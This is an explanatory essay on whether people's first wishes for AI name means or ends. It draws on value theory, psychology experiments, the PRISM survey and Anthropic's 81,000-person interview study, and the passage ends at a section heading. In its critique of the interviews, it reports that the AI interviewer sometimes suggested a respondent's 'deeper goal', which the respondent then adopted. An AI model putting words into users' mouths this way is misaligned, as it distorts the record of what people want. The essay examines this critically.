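# Do people's stated wishes for AI name means rather than ends, and would reflection change them?

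## The argument and the distinctions it rests on

When people say what they want from artificial intelligence, they often name a means to something else. Someone may want AI to automate their email, but if an interviewer asks what the automation would give them, the answer may be evenings with their family. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that wishes about email led to answers like this in the company's interviews with users of its Claude models.

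One argument about how to design AI starts from cases like this. On this view, the first answer is immature, careful reflection would lead people to replace their requests for faster work or more money with the things they value for their own sake, and AI should aim at those things instead. A closely related idea is "volition", which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) used in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to mean what a person would choose with better knowledge and thought, as opposed to what they actually decide.

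The argument needs fixed terms because different senses of "what people really want" are easy to confuse. A *stated wish* is what a person says they want from AI when first asked, before any probing or deliberation. *Reflection* is any process of learning facts, weighing arguments, imagining outcomes or examining one's own motives that may alter a wish. A *reflected wish* is what the person would want after a specified process of reflection, whether or not that process takes place.

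### Means and ends

A person has an *instrumental wish* when they want something because they expect it to bring about something else. A *terminal value*, or *end*, is something a person wants for its own sake.

English blurs the two. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, points out that a person can want to save their sister's life and want to give her penicillin, with the same verb for both, although they would fight to keep the penicillin away from her if they thought it would kill her. The essay then sets up a small formal model in which the difference is sharp. An agent has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function U that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability P(o | a) for each outcome o given each action a. The expected utility of an action is

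EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a), summed over all outcomes o,

and the agent takes the action that scores highest. If the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and 30% without, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3. Terminal values are in U. Penicillin has no entry there at all; its appeal comes entirely from P, that is, from beliefs about what leads to what. An agent who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting it, and U would be the same as before.

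We can't read U off a real person. In *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek caution that nobody knows how well the concept applies to living things. Still, a rough test that works in ordinary speech is whether the person would still want the first thing if they already had the further end by some other route.

Suppose the email user moves to a job that finishes at four and leaves every evening free. If they no longer care about automating their email, automation was a means to free evenings. If they still want it, they may have another, unmentioned purpose, such as relief from dread of the inbox, and the test has to be repeated with that supplied too. The wish looks like an end only if they still have it after every such round. Gloor (2015) applies the same test to biodiversity in *Means and Ends*, by imagining a rare rodent species on which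 nothing else depends and asking whether it would still matter. Gloor considers the test necessary because a means that reliably goes along with an end in normal life is easy to mistake for one.

The second answer may not be an end either. In an example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, somebody wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and it takes a moment to notice that they want less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. Evenings with family might be a means for some people, such as a way to keep a marriage going, and an end for others.

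A person can also want something both as a means and as an end. *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy tutorial from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of freedom, which a person may want both because it promotes their happiness and for its own sake. Under the test, such a mixed wish weakens but doesn't disappear. Someone who wants AI to help them write songs, partly to sell them and partly for the songs themselves, would want the help somewhat less after a large inheritance but would keep writing.

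The test shows only whether a person would still want something if they already had the further end it supposedly serves. It does not show whether they would ever give that thing up, because other things can outweigh an end. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* also observes, a person might let their sister die if saving her would somehow destroy the Earth, and that would not make her life a means.

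Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, raises harder cases. People value a family heirloom because of the relative it came from, so their valuing depends on something else, yet several philosophers hold that they value the heirloom partly for its own sake. Parts of wholes are also hard to classify. A cup of sugar is part of the cake, not a cause of it like the oven, and cooking dinner with one's mother is part of time with family in much the same way. If someone tries to imagine having the family time by some other route, with no dinners and no conversation, there is not much left to imagine. Tenen proposes looking at the person's reasons. Roughly, someone values a thing for the sake of something else when they see reason to get it, protect it or use it because they want it to contribute to that other thing, whether as a cause or as a part. For email and money, this will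 usually agree with the simpler test. Where the two give different results, the reasons are probably the better guide.

### Three claims in one argument

With those terms in hand, the argument comes apart into three claims:

- **The first-answer claim.** What people first say they want from AI mostly names means.
- **The reflection claim.** Reflection would move their wishes toward ends.
- **The weight claim.** The reflected wish deserves more weight than the stated one, so AI should serve it.

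Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone may want their email automated to free up their evenings, think it over for a month, check every relevant fact, and still want it automated because that is the best way to free up their evenings. Their stated wish named a means, and reflection did not change it. Or reflection might change people's wishes in a predictable way, but the change might deserve no respect because fatigue or a persuasive interviewer caused it. A philosopher could also accept the weight claim and reject the other two, holding that reflected wishes always take priority but that, where AI is concerned, they hardly ever differ from stated ones. The weight claim would then be true but make no practical difference.

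The word "so" in the weight claim also skips a step. Even if a reflected wish has more authority, it doesn't follow that an AI system may act on it before the person has done the reflecting. The judgement about authority is also difficult. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes human preferences as layers of short-term wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which coexist and sometimes conflict, and concludes that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Anyone who takes for granted that it should be the abstract values has assumed much of what the argument is supposed to establish.

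### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a person's later answer does differ from their first. There are three quite different things that may have happened.

In a *disclosure*, the person states an end they held all along, and nothing they want has changed. The email user who says "evenings with my family" wanted those evenings before anyone asked, and still wants the email automated.

In a *correction of means*, the person keeps the end but wants a different way to reach it. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who prefers fish to meat only because they believe avoiding meat will lower their cholesterol. If they learned that it would not, they would no longer prefer fish but would still be concerned about their cholesterol.

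A *change of ends* is a change in what a person wants for its own sake. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who decides that a healthy life, free of nagging friends, matters more than cigarettes. The smoker quits and at first still craves cigarettes, but after months without smoking, the craving turns into an aversion. The decision to quit was a trade between two things the smoker already wanted, whereas the aversion is a new preference that formed without any new belief.

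The formal model separates the three. In an invented example, the email user assigns utility 1 to an evening at home and 0 to an evening at the desk. They think automation would free a given evening with probability 0.6 and that asking their manager for fixed hours would do it with probability 0.4, so they want automation. Then they learn that their employer fills any time saved with new work. They lower their estimate for automation to 0.2 and now want fixed hours. This is a correction of means, because P has changed and U has not. If they instead came to love the work and valued an evening at the desk more than one at home, U would have changed. A disclosure changes only what the listener knows and leaves both P and U as they were.

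New information can change people's ends as well as correct their choice of means. In another of the cases in *Preference Change*, a woman who would rather eat fish than soup tastes a soup made with turmeric, which she had never heard of, and from then on prefers that soup to fish. She learned something, but it wasn't a better way to reach an old goal. It changed her ranking of the old options, since without this discovery she would still have preferred fish to soup. So a researcher who finds that facts changed people's wishes does not yet know whether their means or their ends changed.

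Disclosing an existing end, changing plans in light of new facts, and changing ends can all produce the same pair of answers, "automate my email" before and "evenings with my family" after, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. When people in an interview move from the first answer to the second because they were asked why, this is good evidence that they can name a further purpose, but not that they have stopped wanting their email automated or would stop after a month of thought. An experiment in which people receive new facts and switch plans shows that their plans depended on their beliefs, but their ends may never change. If an experiment finds that deliberation changes people's ends, this counts, if anything, against reading the same answers as disclosure, since a disclosed end should have been there from the start. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know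 what people believed at each point and how much they already wanted the supposed end before the process began.

Corrections of means raise a further difficulty for the claim that reflection moves people toward ends. Fixed working hours are as much a means as automated email, so a person who switches from wanting one to wanting the other has improved their wish, in their own view, without moving it closer to an end. Even plenty of evidence that reflection corrects people's plans could therefore fail to show that it moves them toward ends.

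Asking people what they want may help to create the answer, rather than disclose an end they already held. Kanwal and Tran review decades of work in which the preferences people expressed changed with the wording of a question, the order of questions, or whether people rated options or priced them, and they treat elicitation as itself an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that can be resolved in exactly one way, where the person has yet to work out an answer that already exists, from those that can be resolved in several ways, where it is undetermined which answer the person will reach. Someone in the latter position who says "my family" on Sunday might have said "my painting" on Monday, and neither reply would have disclosed a settled end. This does not show that genuine disclosure is rare, but it does make a quick and fluent second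 answer weaker evidence of a long-held end than it seems.

### What "immature" adds

Someone who calls a stated wish immature predicts that it will change and also judges that the later wish will be better, as people expect an adult's judgement to be better than a child's. Yudkowsky draws on the same idea when he describes humanity's wish as it would be if people "had grown up farther together". Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that illustrate why the prediction and the judgement need separate support.

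Suppose a person is excited about a holiday. They can book it now or wait until morning, and if they wait there is a 50% chance that they will no longer think it worth the price. Now suppose a person at a market believes that the goods are never worth what the hawkers ask. They can ignore the hawkers, or they can listen and run a 50% risk of being talked into buying. The two cases have the same decision tree: a present preference, a choice between acting on it and leaving it open, and even odds that it will reverse if left open. Yet most people would say that the holidaymaker should sleep on it and trust the later preference, while the shopper should walk on and trust the earlier one.

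The forecast cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in each case. Cadilhac and colleagues attribute the difference to a standing preference against acting on impulse, which concerns the kind of agent one wants to be, not the state one ends up in. The hawkers' pressure may matter more than the shopper's impulsiveness, but on either account the verdict depends on a standard for telling good ways of changing one's mind from bad ones, which a prediction that someone will change their mind does not provide.

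That standard is harder to supply for some kinds of shift than for others. With a disclosure, there is no better or worse wish to compare. The first answer was at most an incomplete report, so it is wrong to call it immature. With a correction of means, the person's own end largely supplies the standard. Fixed hours are better than automated email if they yield more free evenings, and the person would have agreed all along that evenings were what counted. A change of ends is much harder to grade. The ex-smoker looks back on cigarettes with distaste, but a year earlier might have felt equal distaste at the thought of a life without them. At either time, the person can use their current preferences to call the other view mistaken, so a judgment that one view is more mature has to rest on something else, such as how the change came about.

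## Why a first answer about AI tends to name a means

Someone's first request to AI may be help with email for reasons more ordinary than a poor grasp of what matters to them, and most of those reasons would apply equally to a person who had spent years thinking about how to live.

### Tasks, limits and recent news

The most obvious cause is that the question invites people to name a task. When an assistant in a hardware shop asks what a customer needs, the customer says "a drill bit", even if they came because they want a home they're proud of. The assistant can't sell them that, and can guess the purpose anyway. Most people think of AI as a tool, so they answer a question about what it should do in the same way.

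People also tend to ask only for what they think the tool can deliver. In the formal model from the previous section, an action's score depends on the probabilities P as well as the utilities U. Someone may value company above everything, but if they think software has almost no chance of providing it, company will not appear among their wishes for AI. One way around this is a "magic wand" question, which asks people to ignore what is feasible. Without it, first answers could change a good deal as AI improves, even if nobody's ends change.

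People take much of their wording from recent experience and the media. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Five people mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Many more insisted on accuracy, often adding "always" or "every time", which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think might reflect frustration with AI "hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact) or media attention to them. They also expect people to take for granted, and so leave out, what AI already does well. That doesn't explain every answer, since 22% asked for politeness, which surprised the researchers because most models are already polite.

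### Describing an action by how or by why

Two theories in psychology bear on whether people describe what they do, or want done, in terms of means or purposes. *Action identification theory* starts from the fact that any action has many correct descriptions. *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) gives the example of washing the floors, which may also be cleaning the house and preparing for guests. One description is higher than another if a person does the first by doing the second, so preparing for guests is higher than cleaning the house, which is higher than washing the floors. Low descriptions give the "how" of an action and high ones the "why".

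The theory has three principles. People guide an action by whichever description of it is foremost in their minds; they prefer the higher description when both are available; and they drop to a lower one when they can't keep the action going under the higher one. An inexperienced cook who sets out to make a meal soon has to think about boiling water and finding the kettle. Wegner and colleagues also interviewed people who were getting married, who tended to describe it as expressing their love a month before the wedding, but as hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit the day before.

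In one of the founding experiments, 40 students who drank coffee daily had some in a laboratory, either from an ordinary cup or from one fastened on top of a tin can full of rocks, about 20 cm high and weighing half a kilogram. A separate group of 32 students had shown that the awkward cup made people more likely to give "how" descriptions of drinking, such as "swallowing". After the coffee, each student filled in a leading questionnaire that suggested either that coffee made them seek stimulation or that it made them avoid it. They then listened to music through headphones and set the volume on a scale from 1 to 7.

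Students with the awkward cups followed the suggestion. Their average setting was 5.47 if they had read in the questionnaire that coffee makes them seek stimulation and 4.03 if they had read the opposite. With ordinary cups the averages were reversed, at 4.22 and 5.20, but that difference was not statistically significant. Wegner and colleagues conclude that people who are thinking about the details of an action are more open to a new account of why they are doing it. Each group had only 8 to 13 students, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

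The theory gives less support than one might expect to the claim that first answers about AI mostly name means. By default, it holds, people prefer to describe what they do by its purpose. Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) call this a natural inclination, but add that the concern to perform well often leads people to focus on the mechanics. That exception may matter a lot here, because people mostly want help with things that are going badly. Someone struggling with their inbox is in the same position as the student with the awkward cup, so the theory predicts that they will talk about the inbox.

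The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with follow-up questions. If a person is absorbed in the details of their email and an interviewer hints at a purpose, the person may adopt it on the spot. Their answer would then seem to reveal an end they already had, although the interviewer had supplied it.

Construal level theory makes a similar distinction but ties it to distance. Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* (2003) that people picture distant events by a few abstract and essential features, including their goals, and near events by concrete details, including the means. They propose that details usually become available only as an event approaches, so people form a habit of thinking abstractly about the far future and keep to it even when they have the same information about near and distant events.

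In Liberman and Trope's founding experiment, published in 1998, participants imagined doing various things either tomorrow or next year and described them in their own words. Reading a science fiction book might be "broadening my horizons" or "flipping pages". Participants gave purposes more often for next year and methods more often for tomorrow. In a second part, they chose between two descriptions of each of 19 activities, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. They again chose purposes more often for next year.

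The effect of distance in time may be close to zero. If it were large, it could explain first answers about AI, since people ask for help with this week's email and not with the shape of their lives in ten years. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice part as one of four experiments run across 78 laboratories. The original had 32 participants and an effect of d = 0.92, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.92 standard deviations apart. The repeat had 2,941 participants and an effect of 0.08. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 purposes out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09.

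*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project that defends the theory, attributes the result to problems including inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that do find an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues had already checked for inattention by dropping everyone who failed a comprehension question. The estimate stayed at 0.08 but was no longer distinguishable from zero. They did not repeat the part in which people used their own words, which is most like an open question about AI. So the theory may still be right about such questions, but for now we can't rely on it for much of the explanation.

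Neither theory is about ends in the previous section's sense. "Securing the house" explains why someone turns a key, but a secure house is itself a means to being safe.

### What 1,500 people asked for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed data from PRISM, a public dataset on what people want from AI language models. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples for the United States and the United Kingdom that match the census. The survey took place in late 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

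PRISM asked participants to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe the "characteristics, personality traits or features" it should consistently show. They could also name behaviour or content they didn't want to see and say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, such as professional assistance or storytelling. It asked for two to five sentences. The average answer was 40 words long, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences rather than exhaustive or deeply reflective ones.

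Each answer was coded against a list of values to record whether the person wanted each one, rejected it or had mixed feelings. Truthfulness came first at 49%, followed by a group of traits around helpfulness, friendship and love (23%); practical utility (22%); politeness (22%); and keeping people safe (21%).

Even the 49% wanted different things. Most simply asked for "facts" or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them form their own opinion, some wanted sources that reflect expert consensus, and a smaller group pointed to processes such as peer review. Others wanted knowledge even where it is unpopular, or asked the AI to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". An AI that deferred to expert consensus would please those who asked for it but could easily annoy those who wanted unpopular knowledge.

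Many answers also came with conditions. One person wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language "unless expressly requested". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale stress this distinction between AI's default behavior and its behavior on request because companies often train models on people's choices between two responses, and such a choice can't express it. The distinction is also fairly sophisticated for 40 words, since these people had noticed that a rule they liked would sometimes get in their way or someone else's, and had allowed exceptions.

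The percentages are less reliable than they look. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model coded the same sample, and its agreement with the first coder was 0.55. The human coders disagreed especially about the helpfulness and friendship category and about requests for customisation. Truthfulness leads by enough that it would probably still rank first with a different coder, but the order of the values just above 20% could well change.

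### Are these traits means?

PRISM asked people for traits and they supplied traits, so their answers do not look much like "automate my email". This is some evidence that the form of a question controls the form of the answer. The contexts people mentioned are further evidence, since many distinguished professional settings from storytelling, the two examples in the instructions.

Still, we can apply the previous section's test to these traits by asking whether the person would want the trait even if they had already achieved the further end another way.

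Some requests are clearly for means. People who want an AI to "always cite its sources" presumably want to check its claims or rely on them. Most would lose interest in the citations if they could be certain that every claim was true. The same is true of requests for concise answers or clarifying questions.

Truthfulness is harder to classify as a means or an end. For someone who asks a chatbot about medication doses or train times, accuracy is a means to good health or to catching the train. But one theme among the people who objected to guardrails (restrictions on what a model will say) was wanting the truth even if "it hurts". They may think painful truths lead to better decisions, or they may want to know how things are whether or not it helps them. In the second case, knowledge is an end for them, and a truthful AI is at most one step away from it.

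People often did give a reason for wanting neutrality. Eighteen percent rejected an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted it to leave decisions to humans so that they could "make their own decision". Neutrality seems here to be a means to deciding for oneself. It could also be part of deciding for oneself, as cooking together is part of time with family, because a person may feel that a choice an AI has steered is not fully theirs. Deciding for oneself is a good candidate for an end, since people often want to make their own choices even where someone else would choose better.

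About 15% of respondents mentioned human-likeness; of those, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Some who wanted it probably just find a natural tone easier to work with. A few wanted AI to "act as a virtual friend". Friendship is a standard example of something people value for its own sake, but it isn't clear that these respondents were asking for friendship in that sense. One respondent wanted AI to "create the illusion that it can empathize", seemingly for the comfort of feeling understood, which a human friend might have provided without the illusion. Among the objections, one worry was that AI might "replace human relationships", which suggests that some people rejected human-like AI to protect an end.

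In all three cases, the same words could name a means or an end, and PRISM can't show which. The question did not ask why people wanted a trait, and the codes record whether someone wants truthfulness, for example, but not why. The written coding instructions also barred the language model from inferring anything beyond explicit statements. That is sensible for a content analysis, but it leaves out most of the information the test needs.

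The values that nobody requested include meaning in life, inner harmony and self-respect. These look like ends, but their absence doesn't support the claim that first answers tend to name means, because the codebook defined them as traits of the AI. "Meaning in life" stood for an AI that seeks a sense of purpose, which a respondent who wants a meaningful life has no reason to request. "Wealth" stood for an AI that earns money for its developers.

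### Immature wishes or short answers

People may give such answers because they have only a couple of minutes, a narrow question and room for a few sentences, rather than because their wishes are immature. If so, their ends are already formed, or at least as settled as they will ever be, but the format gives people no chance to state them.

PRISM offers a partial check, because the same survey also asked people to rate the importance of particular attributes from 0 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report the average ratings for 1,396 of the participants. The categories in the two studies match only roughly, but the contrast is large:

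| Attribute | Average importance when the survey named it, 0–100 (Chen and colleagues) | Share who asked for it in their own words (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 88.7 | 49% |
| Safety | 80.5 | 21% |
| Diversity of perspectives | 76.0 | 10% |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 9% |

Presumably few people became much keener on safety between one part of the survey and another. Ratings like these are probably inflated, since nothing stops people from calling everything important, but they suggest that many people who left safety out of their 40 words cared about it. If a short answer can omit a trait that people readily endorse when a survey names it, it can omit an end in the same way. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that a trait's absence from an answer does not mean the person doesn't want it.

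Concrete requests were also a better guide to what people would reward than the word "immature" suggests, at least for length. The participants in PRISM later talked with AI models and rated their responses. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the abstract attributes did not predict how they treated length.

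Participants' abstract priorities also partly matched the responses they favoured. Those who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour responses from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not responses whose text scored higher on automatic measures of it. Chen and colleagues point out that a weak link between what people say and what they reward can come from limited self-insight, from measures that don't match what people have in mind, or from preferences that vary with the context. Only limited self-insight would directly support the charge of immaturity, and their results suggest that the measures account for part of the gap.

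None of this shows that the rival account is correct. Some people may really not know what they want AI for, and others may have no settled answer until a question prompts them to construct one. To find out, researchers would have to vary the wording of the question and the time allowed for answering it separately. PRISM varied neither, since everyone got the same instructions. The follow-up that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend would ask people directly about particular values and tell them about the trade-offs. That would change the question and the information together, so it couldn't separate the two accounts by itself. A simpler study might, by giving people the same few minutes and the same few sentences but asking how they want their lives to go with AI in them. If they wrote straight away about their families or their health, then the wording would have brought out those ends without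 any reflection.

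## What people say when asked what their wish would give them

Since the late 1970s, market researchers have followed up short first answers with *laddering*, in which the interviewer repeatedly asks why an answer matters. This moves the person from the features of a product to its consequences and then to their own values. In December 2025, Anthropic asked about 81,000 people a shorter series of similar questions about AI. Their answers are the largest body of evidence on whether people who ask for productivity want something beyond it.

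### How laddering works

*Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) traces laddering to clinical psychology. Dennis Hinkle developed it in his 1965 doctoral thesis to map which of a person's beliefs rest on which others. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman adapted it for consumer research as part of *means-end chain theory*. According to this theory, people choose products for their attributes, want those attributes for their consequences, and care about the consequences because of personal values such as security or happiness.

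Reynolds and Gutman (1988) describe the procedure in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. The interviewer first gets the person to name a difference between products, for instance by showing them three and asking how two are alike but differ from the third. The person says which side of the difference they prefer. The interviewer then asks, "Why is that important to you?", and repeats the question for each answer. One woman in a study of salty snacks preferred flavoured crisps for their strong taste. She said the strong taste made her eat less, which kept her from getting fat. That gave her a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem.

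A ladder for the email user might look like this (the example is invented):

- **Feature:** the assistant drafts replies to routine email.
- **Consequence:** email takes half an hour a day instead of two hours.
- **Consequence:** I leave work at five.
- **Consequence:** I have dinner with my children.
- **Value:** being close to my family.

Each line answers "why is that important?" about the line above it. If the person can't say why leaving work at five matters, Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen if they didn't, which they call *negative laddering*. An answer such as "I'd get home after the kids are asleep" lets the interview continue.

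Each step is also a belief about what leads to what, so it belongs to P in the formal model. The ladder records the person's belief that shorter email sessions will get them home by dinner, but that belief may be wrong.

The top rung is also not always an end in the sense used here. Consumer researchers call their highest rungs "terminal values", but Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues list prosperity as an example, and most people want prosperity largely for what it makes possible.

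A more basic weakness is the method's stopping rule. The interviewer keeps asking until a value appears, so a ladder can't easily end with someone who likes flavoured crisps for their taste and has no further reason. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report a common criticism that repeated "why" questions make answers artificially abstract, because people look for arguments to justify what they do. *Laddering*, an entry in AQR's glossary for market researchers, warns that the questions can be intrusive and stressful. Researchers have also reached conflicting conclusions about whether people's answers really form a hierarchy. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) ask whether this is because some of the studies violated the method's assumptions.

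Reynolds and Gutman themselves say that people often can't readily give a reason because they have never thought about it. They expect people to "discover" the reason with some help. Some probably do, but others may be making one up.

### What Anthropic asked and what people wanted

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. For studies of this kind, Claude drafts the interview guide, researchers revise and finalise it, and Claude adapts its follow-up questions to what each person says. Saffron Huang led the study, which Anthropic published in March 2026.

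Three participants have posted their interviews online, and Claude asks its questions in the same order in all three. It first asks what they last used an AI chatbot for. It then asks what they would choose if they "could wave a magic wand and AI could help" with anything in their lives. It follows up by asking what this would make possible, often with a phrase like "the larger hope". Later, it asks whether AI has ever taken a step towards the vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the vision or to what the person values.

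All three people wished for help with tasks, even though a magic wand should remove worries about feasibility, one of the reasons given earlier why first answers name means. But they had just been describing a technical job, such as fixing a Wi-Fi problem or writing code. The magic-wand question is also still about what AI could help with, so it isn't quite the open question of how people want their lives to go.

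Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one category:

| What people most wanted | Share | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to focus on harder or more meaningful work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, emotional wellbeing, health, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, organisation, a lighter mental load |
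| Time freedom | 11.1% | Time for family, friends, hobbies, travel and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, security, escape from economic constraints |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate and inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Knowledge, skills, intellectual curiosity |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music, films or books |

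The remaining 1% or so did not describe a vision.

Anthropic reports that "many" people began with productivity but named other priorities when the interviewer asked about the hope behind it. An office worker in Colombia said AI made them more efficient and had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday "instead of finishing tasks". A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more books.

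Anthropic's report gives no figure for the "many" answers that moved under probing, and the number is hard to work out from the shares in each category. The report describes the classifier as categorising whole conversations, but the caption to the chart of wishes describes it as working from answers to the magic-wand question. If it used only the first answers, the shares can't show how many moved later.

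If the classification used whole conversations, the 11.1% under time freedom would include both people who started with email and ended with their families and people who mentioned their families straight away. Those who moved from email to family would be at most about a ninth of respondents, not counting anyone for whom family was a secondary wish. Adding life management and financial independence, where some people presumably also started with productivity, raises the total to 34.3%. Professional excellence would still be the largest category, even after the interviewer had asked people what their wish would give them.

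The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* claims much more than these figures support. It describes productivity as a vocabulary people had "borrowed from the technology itself" and concludes that they wanted time most, although time freedom came fourth. About a third of visions fall under what Anthropic calls making room for life, but that group includes people who want money and people who want a better calendar. Another quarter or so wanted better work or a business of their own, and for many of them, work may be a large part of what they care about rather than an obstacle to it.

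### How the interviewer asked

Reynolds and Gutman want the interviewer to be an interested but neutral recorder. Anthropic's follow-up, "What's the larger hope behind having that kind of assistant?", isn't neutral because it presupposes a larger hope, and a cooperative person will usually come up with one. A neutral version would be something like "Do you want this for some further reason, or just for itself?"

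The interviewer sometimes supplied the answer. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual-effects artist wishes for an assistant that would keep track of his life without being asked. When Claude asks about the larger hope, he says he would be more organised, wouldn't worry about forgetting things, and wouldn't have to buy his own groceries. Claude then suggests that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" so he can focus on the work that matters to him, and asks whether that sounds right. He says "Yeah", then talks about how hard life is with ADHD and how much he wants help.

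He had earlier mentioned his passions and career, so Claude had some basis for the goal. But he hadn't said he wanted fewer things to remember so that he could do work that mattered, and his next words suggest he wanted life to be less of a struggle. A person listing groceries and calendar entries may be as easy to lead as the coffee drinkers with the awkward cups.

The other two transcripts are less leading, and neither arrives at family or leisure. The software developer who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508* wanted help with research and planning for his side projects. When Claude asked what this would free him to do, he said he wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony", and after another question he talked about the care he puts into how things are made. In *what the ai*, someone who wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling said it would let them work on independent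 games much more often. Claude summarised this and moved on without asking why they wanted to make games, so the transcript doesn't show whether making games is an end for this person or a means to something else.

The interviews that three people chose to publish show the wording, and show that the probing was much shorter than in a proper laddering interview. Three self-selected people can't represent 80,508, though.

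An AI interviewer is not necessarily worse than a human one. In a pilot for *AInterviewer* (2026), a platform for AI-led interviews, researchers randomly assigned 40 people to either a trained human or the AI, both through a chat window. The answers did not differ significantly in specificity or relevance, and the AI interviews produced more text overall, although the researchers did not conclude that AI could replace expert interviewers. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, though people can still follow an interviewer's hints when they find it impartial.

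Anthropic also used Claude at nearly every stage, to ask the questions, sort the answers and pick out representative quotes, which a small research team then reviewed. If Claude tends to infer a deeper human need behind a request for faster work, that would affect both what people said and how Claude sorted their answers. A second team could check part of this by giving a sample of transcripts to people who had not seen the follow-up questions and having them code the answers.

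The sample is also a problem because everyone in it used Claude. Anthropic points out that these were active users who had already found AI worth continuing to use. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, sees a bias towards the advantages of AI for the same reason, but adds that such people at least know what they are talking about. The sample could bias answers about means and ends in either direction. People who use Claude for work may be unusually likely to mention productivity first, but those who volunteer for a 10 to 15 minute conversation about their hopes may also be unusually ready to explain why they want it.

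### What the fears add

When asked how AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values, people raised an average of 2.3 concerns, and about 11% raised none. The most common were unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%). Several other concerns seem closer to possible ends: loss of autonomy and agency (21.9%), cognitive atrophy, meaning the decline of one's own skills and thinking (16.3%), loss of meaning or creativity (11.7%), and harm to wellbeing or dependence on AI (11.2%).

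Fears can reveal ends, as negative laddering does, because people often notice what they value when they imagine losing it. Some of the examples come close to the first section's test for an end. A lawyer in Israel saves time by having AI review contracts, but worries about losing the ability to read without it. The contracts still get reviewed, so if reading were only a means to that, the lawyer would have nothing to regret. A respondent in South Korea got excellent grades using AI's answers but felt self-reproach at not having learned the material, so grades can't have been the only point of studying.

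These cases don't settle whether the lawyer and the student value reading and knowledge as ends, since the lawyer may need to read well to catch the AI's mistakes, and the student may need the knowledge for a job. The percentages are even harder to interpret. "Autonomy and agency" covers people who dislike becoming passive and people who object to AI making decisions without oversight. Many in the second group may object only because they expect the decisions to be bad, so 21.9% can't be taken as the share of people for whom autonomy is an end.

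In two of the three published interviews, though, the answer about fears was a better candidate for an end than the answer about the larger hope. The visual-effects artist didn't mention his craft when describing his ideal assistant, but when asked what would go against his vision, he said, "I really loved my artform. I loved my process." He added that he would be less angry if AI hadn't cost him income, which makes this a mixed wish of the kind described earlier. The game maker said that an artist's own struggle with a piece mattered as much to them as the result. The questions' wording may explain part of the difference, because the question about fears mentions what people value and the magic-wand question doesn't.

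People sometimes feared getting what they had asked for. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, and Anthropic found that they worried more about this than about not getting the support. Their wish was sincere, but it conflicted with something else they cared about. Repeatedly asking what the support would give them would not have revealed this other concern, because it isn't an end that the support serves.

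### Does everyone want to live better?

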